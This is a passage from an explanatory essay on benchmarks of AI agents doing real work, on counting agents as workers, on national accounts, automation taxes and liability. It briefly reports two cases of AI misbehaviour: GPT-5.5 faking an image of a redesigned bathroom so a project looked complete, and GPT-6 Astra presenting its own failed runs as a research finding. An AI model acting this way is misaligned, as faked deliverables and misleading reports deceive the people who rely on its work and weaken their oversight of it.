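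Scores have risen fast since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In a ranking of 10 November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from giving agents more time and resources. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour for each project, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts their budget at $30. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. An agent that can do a job isn't always cheaper than a person. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, more than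 the freelancers charged on average, though it probably spent less on many of them.

METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the freelance projects. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which freelancers an agent could replace.

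Firms also can't yet rely on AI to do the counting. An AI judge that the Center had calibrated on older models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. To catch this, an evaluator had to open the 3D model and see that the picture didn't match it.

Neither test covers work that requires talking to clients or colleagues. GDPval's instructions also include all the information needed for the task, while employees often have to find it themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

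Scores depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of model. On a newer test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the best model scores just 12%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain in *GDPx* that they chose fields where the most advanced AI could earn the most, such as chip design and trading, and deliberately left out government, property and insurance. The scores of 74%, 41% and 12% are each a share of a different list of tasks, and none of these lists is a sample of the whole economy.

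### Why nine-tenths of a job is not nine-tenths of a worker

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and someone had to notice the mistake before the other results were of any use.

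A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. But AI can take over a single task quite suddenly. Epoch AI removed basic charts from its original test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a job perfectly. How many people this replaces depends on whether one person can do the remaining tenth of several people's jobs. If ten payroll clerks each have a tenth of their work left, one clerk can do all of it, and the AI has replaced nine people. If someone also has to check the AI's work, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the firm needs nearly three clerks and the AI has replaced about seven.

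At a small hotel, AI might take the night-time bookings, prepare the bills and answer guests' questions, leaving the receptionist only the occasional broken key or fire alarm. But nobody knows when the alarm will go off, so someone still has to be there all night, and AI replaces no one even if it does 99% of the tasks.

Counting AI systems as workers can also understate their effect. Epoch AI describes its estimate of 7 million digital workers as a lower bound on the effect of AI that can do a wider range of work, because such AI will also do things that no person could. AI doesn't need to reason better than people to do this. Suppose a weather service has AI translate a flood warning into 40 languages within a minute of issuing it. Human translators might need ten minutes for each version, so the AI has done just under seven hours of human work, less than one worker's day. But no number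 of translators could have finished within a minute, and the faster warning might let people leave their homes in time. A count of human hours replaced would be zero, because the service never employed anyone to translate its warnings.

### Forecasting growth and comparing states

The best reason for counting AI systems as workers is that adding one can raise production by about as much as adding a person would. That similarity is enough for forecasting output, even if the system has no wage or contract. An employer choosing between a person and an AI system cares whether the system can do the job, and a person who loses the job to it is no better off if economists call it capital.

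Counting AI systems as workers also gives a sense of scale. Few people know whether 19 trillion tokens a day is a lot, but anyone can compare 7 million workers with a world workforce of 3.5 billion. Readers may forget, though, that the number covers only tasks AI can already do. Restrepo's compute-equivalent units, which convert people into compute, have the same limitation.

AI agents can switch from writing market reports to searching for software flaws the same day, which human analysts can't. A comparison of the strength of states should therefore use the maximum number of tasks of a given kind that each country's chips could complete if its government redirected them all to that work.

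A count of AI systems as workers also has to record who controls them. An analyst in Berlin is part of Germany's workforce whoever employs her, but a German firm's AI agents may run on chips in Virginia, under a contract with an American company that could suspend the service. The agents add to German output in ordinary times but might be unavailable in a dispute with the United States.

### Official statistics

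Governments compile their economic statistics under an international standard, the System of National Accounts, which already has categories that cover AI. Under the standard, workers are people, and the accounts record their number, hours and pay. Software that a firm uses for more than a year is an asset, like a machine. An AI agent that a firm rents by the hour is a service bought from another firm. The 2025 revision of the standard classifies AI as a kind of software and recommends that countries show it separately.

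In the example, the research firm's daily sales rise by $120,000 and its purchases of services by $24,000, so its value added (sales minus what it buys from other firms) rises by $96,000. The $24,000 appears in the sales of the company that supplies the agents. If that company is abroad, the payment is an import. All of this can be calculated without deciding how many workers the agents are equal to.

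Counting AI agents as employed would do harm by hiding unemployment among people. Suppose a country has 95 million people in work and 5 million looking for it, an unemployment rate of 5%. AI then puts another 5 million people out of work, raising the rate among people to 10%. If the statistics office also counted 100 million agents as employed, the labour force would be 200 million and the official rate would still be 5%.

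Income figures would be just as misleading. The $24,000 a day the firm pays would look like wages, although it goes to the agents' owner, who may live in another country or use the money to buy more chips. The labour share could then seem steady while people's share of income was shrinking.

Even if employment figures leave out AI, other statistics can track it. I think the most useful addition would be a separate table showing how much firms spend on agents, how long the agents run and what share of their work people accept. Spending alone would be misleading, because a fall in price would look like a fall in use.

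### Taxes on automation

A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to count AI systems as workers. In 2017, Bill Gates suggested that if a robot replaces a factory worker who earned $50,000, the government should tax the robot about as much as it taxed the worker. The European Parliament rejected the idea of a robot tax the same year. South Korea announced a milder measure, a cut in its tax break for investment in automation.

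AI agents are unsuitable as a unit of tax because a firm can easily change how many it uses without changing the work done, which it can't easily do with workers. The research firm could merge each team of four agents into one that gathers the figures, writes the report and checks for mistakes. It would then have 250 agents instead of 1,000 and might produce just as many reports.

Taxing worker-equivalents is also difficult, because the bill depends on how they are counted. Suppose the government charges $80 a day for each one, a fifth of an employee's cost. If they are counted by running time, the firm would owe $240,000 a day, far more than the $136,000 it gains from the agents, and it would stop using them. If they are counted by human hours replaced, it would owe $8,000. The second method is closest to what Gates had in mind, but the tax office would have to know how many people the firm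 would otherwise have employed. A new competitor that had never employed report writers could claim that it had replaced nobody.

A 20% tax on what the firm pays for its agents would raise $4,800 a day. It would bring in less but be much easier to enforce, because the supplier's invoices show what the firm paid. The paper *Position* proposed taxing tokens instead, which suppliers also record. But a token from a small model may cost a hundredth as much as one from the best model, so a fixed charge per token would fall mostly on cheap uses. Neither tax would reach a firm that runs an openly available model on its own chips, unless the government also measured what those chips do. A tax on profits would reach that firm and wouldn't require counting agents, though companies can move profits abroad.

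### Who is responsible for mistakes

AI agents can't be held responsible for harm in the way workers can. An employee who gives a client harmful advice can be fired, lose their licence and, in serious cases, go to prison. Their employer usually has to pay for the damage. An AI agent has no money to pay compensation and no career to protect, so punishing it would neither help the client nor discourage other agents from doing the same.

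A Canadian case shows how companies could try to avoid responsibility for AI agents' mistakes if they were allowed to treat the agents as employees with duties of their own. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots a legal status as "electronic persons", but the idea never became law.

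Lattice was right to plan a manager for each agent, since someone should know what an agent is doing and have the power to stop it. A register of agents could name that person without calling the agents staff, but it would also have to show whether the person had enough time for the job. Experts who examined a sample of GPT-5's failures on GDPval rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If the same share of the 1,000 reports that the research firm rejects each day were catastrophic, its staff would have to stop about 30 of them a day.

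An insurer can also misjudge risk by counting agents. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so the risk from 1,000 copies is closer to that from a single employee whose mistake appears in hundreds of reports.
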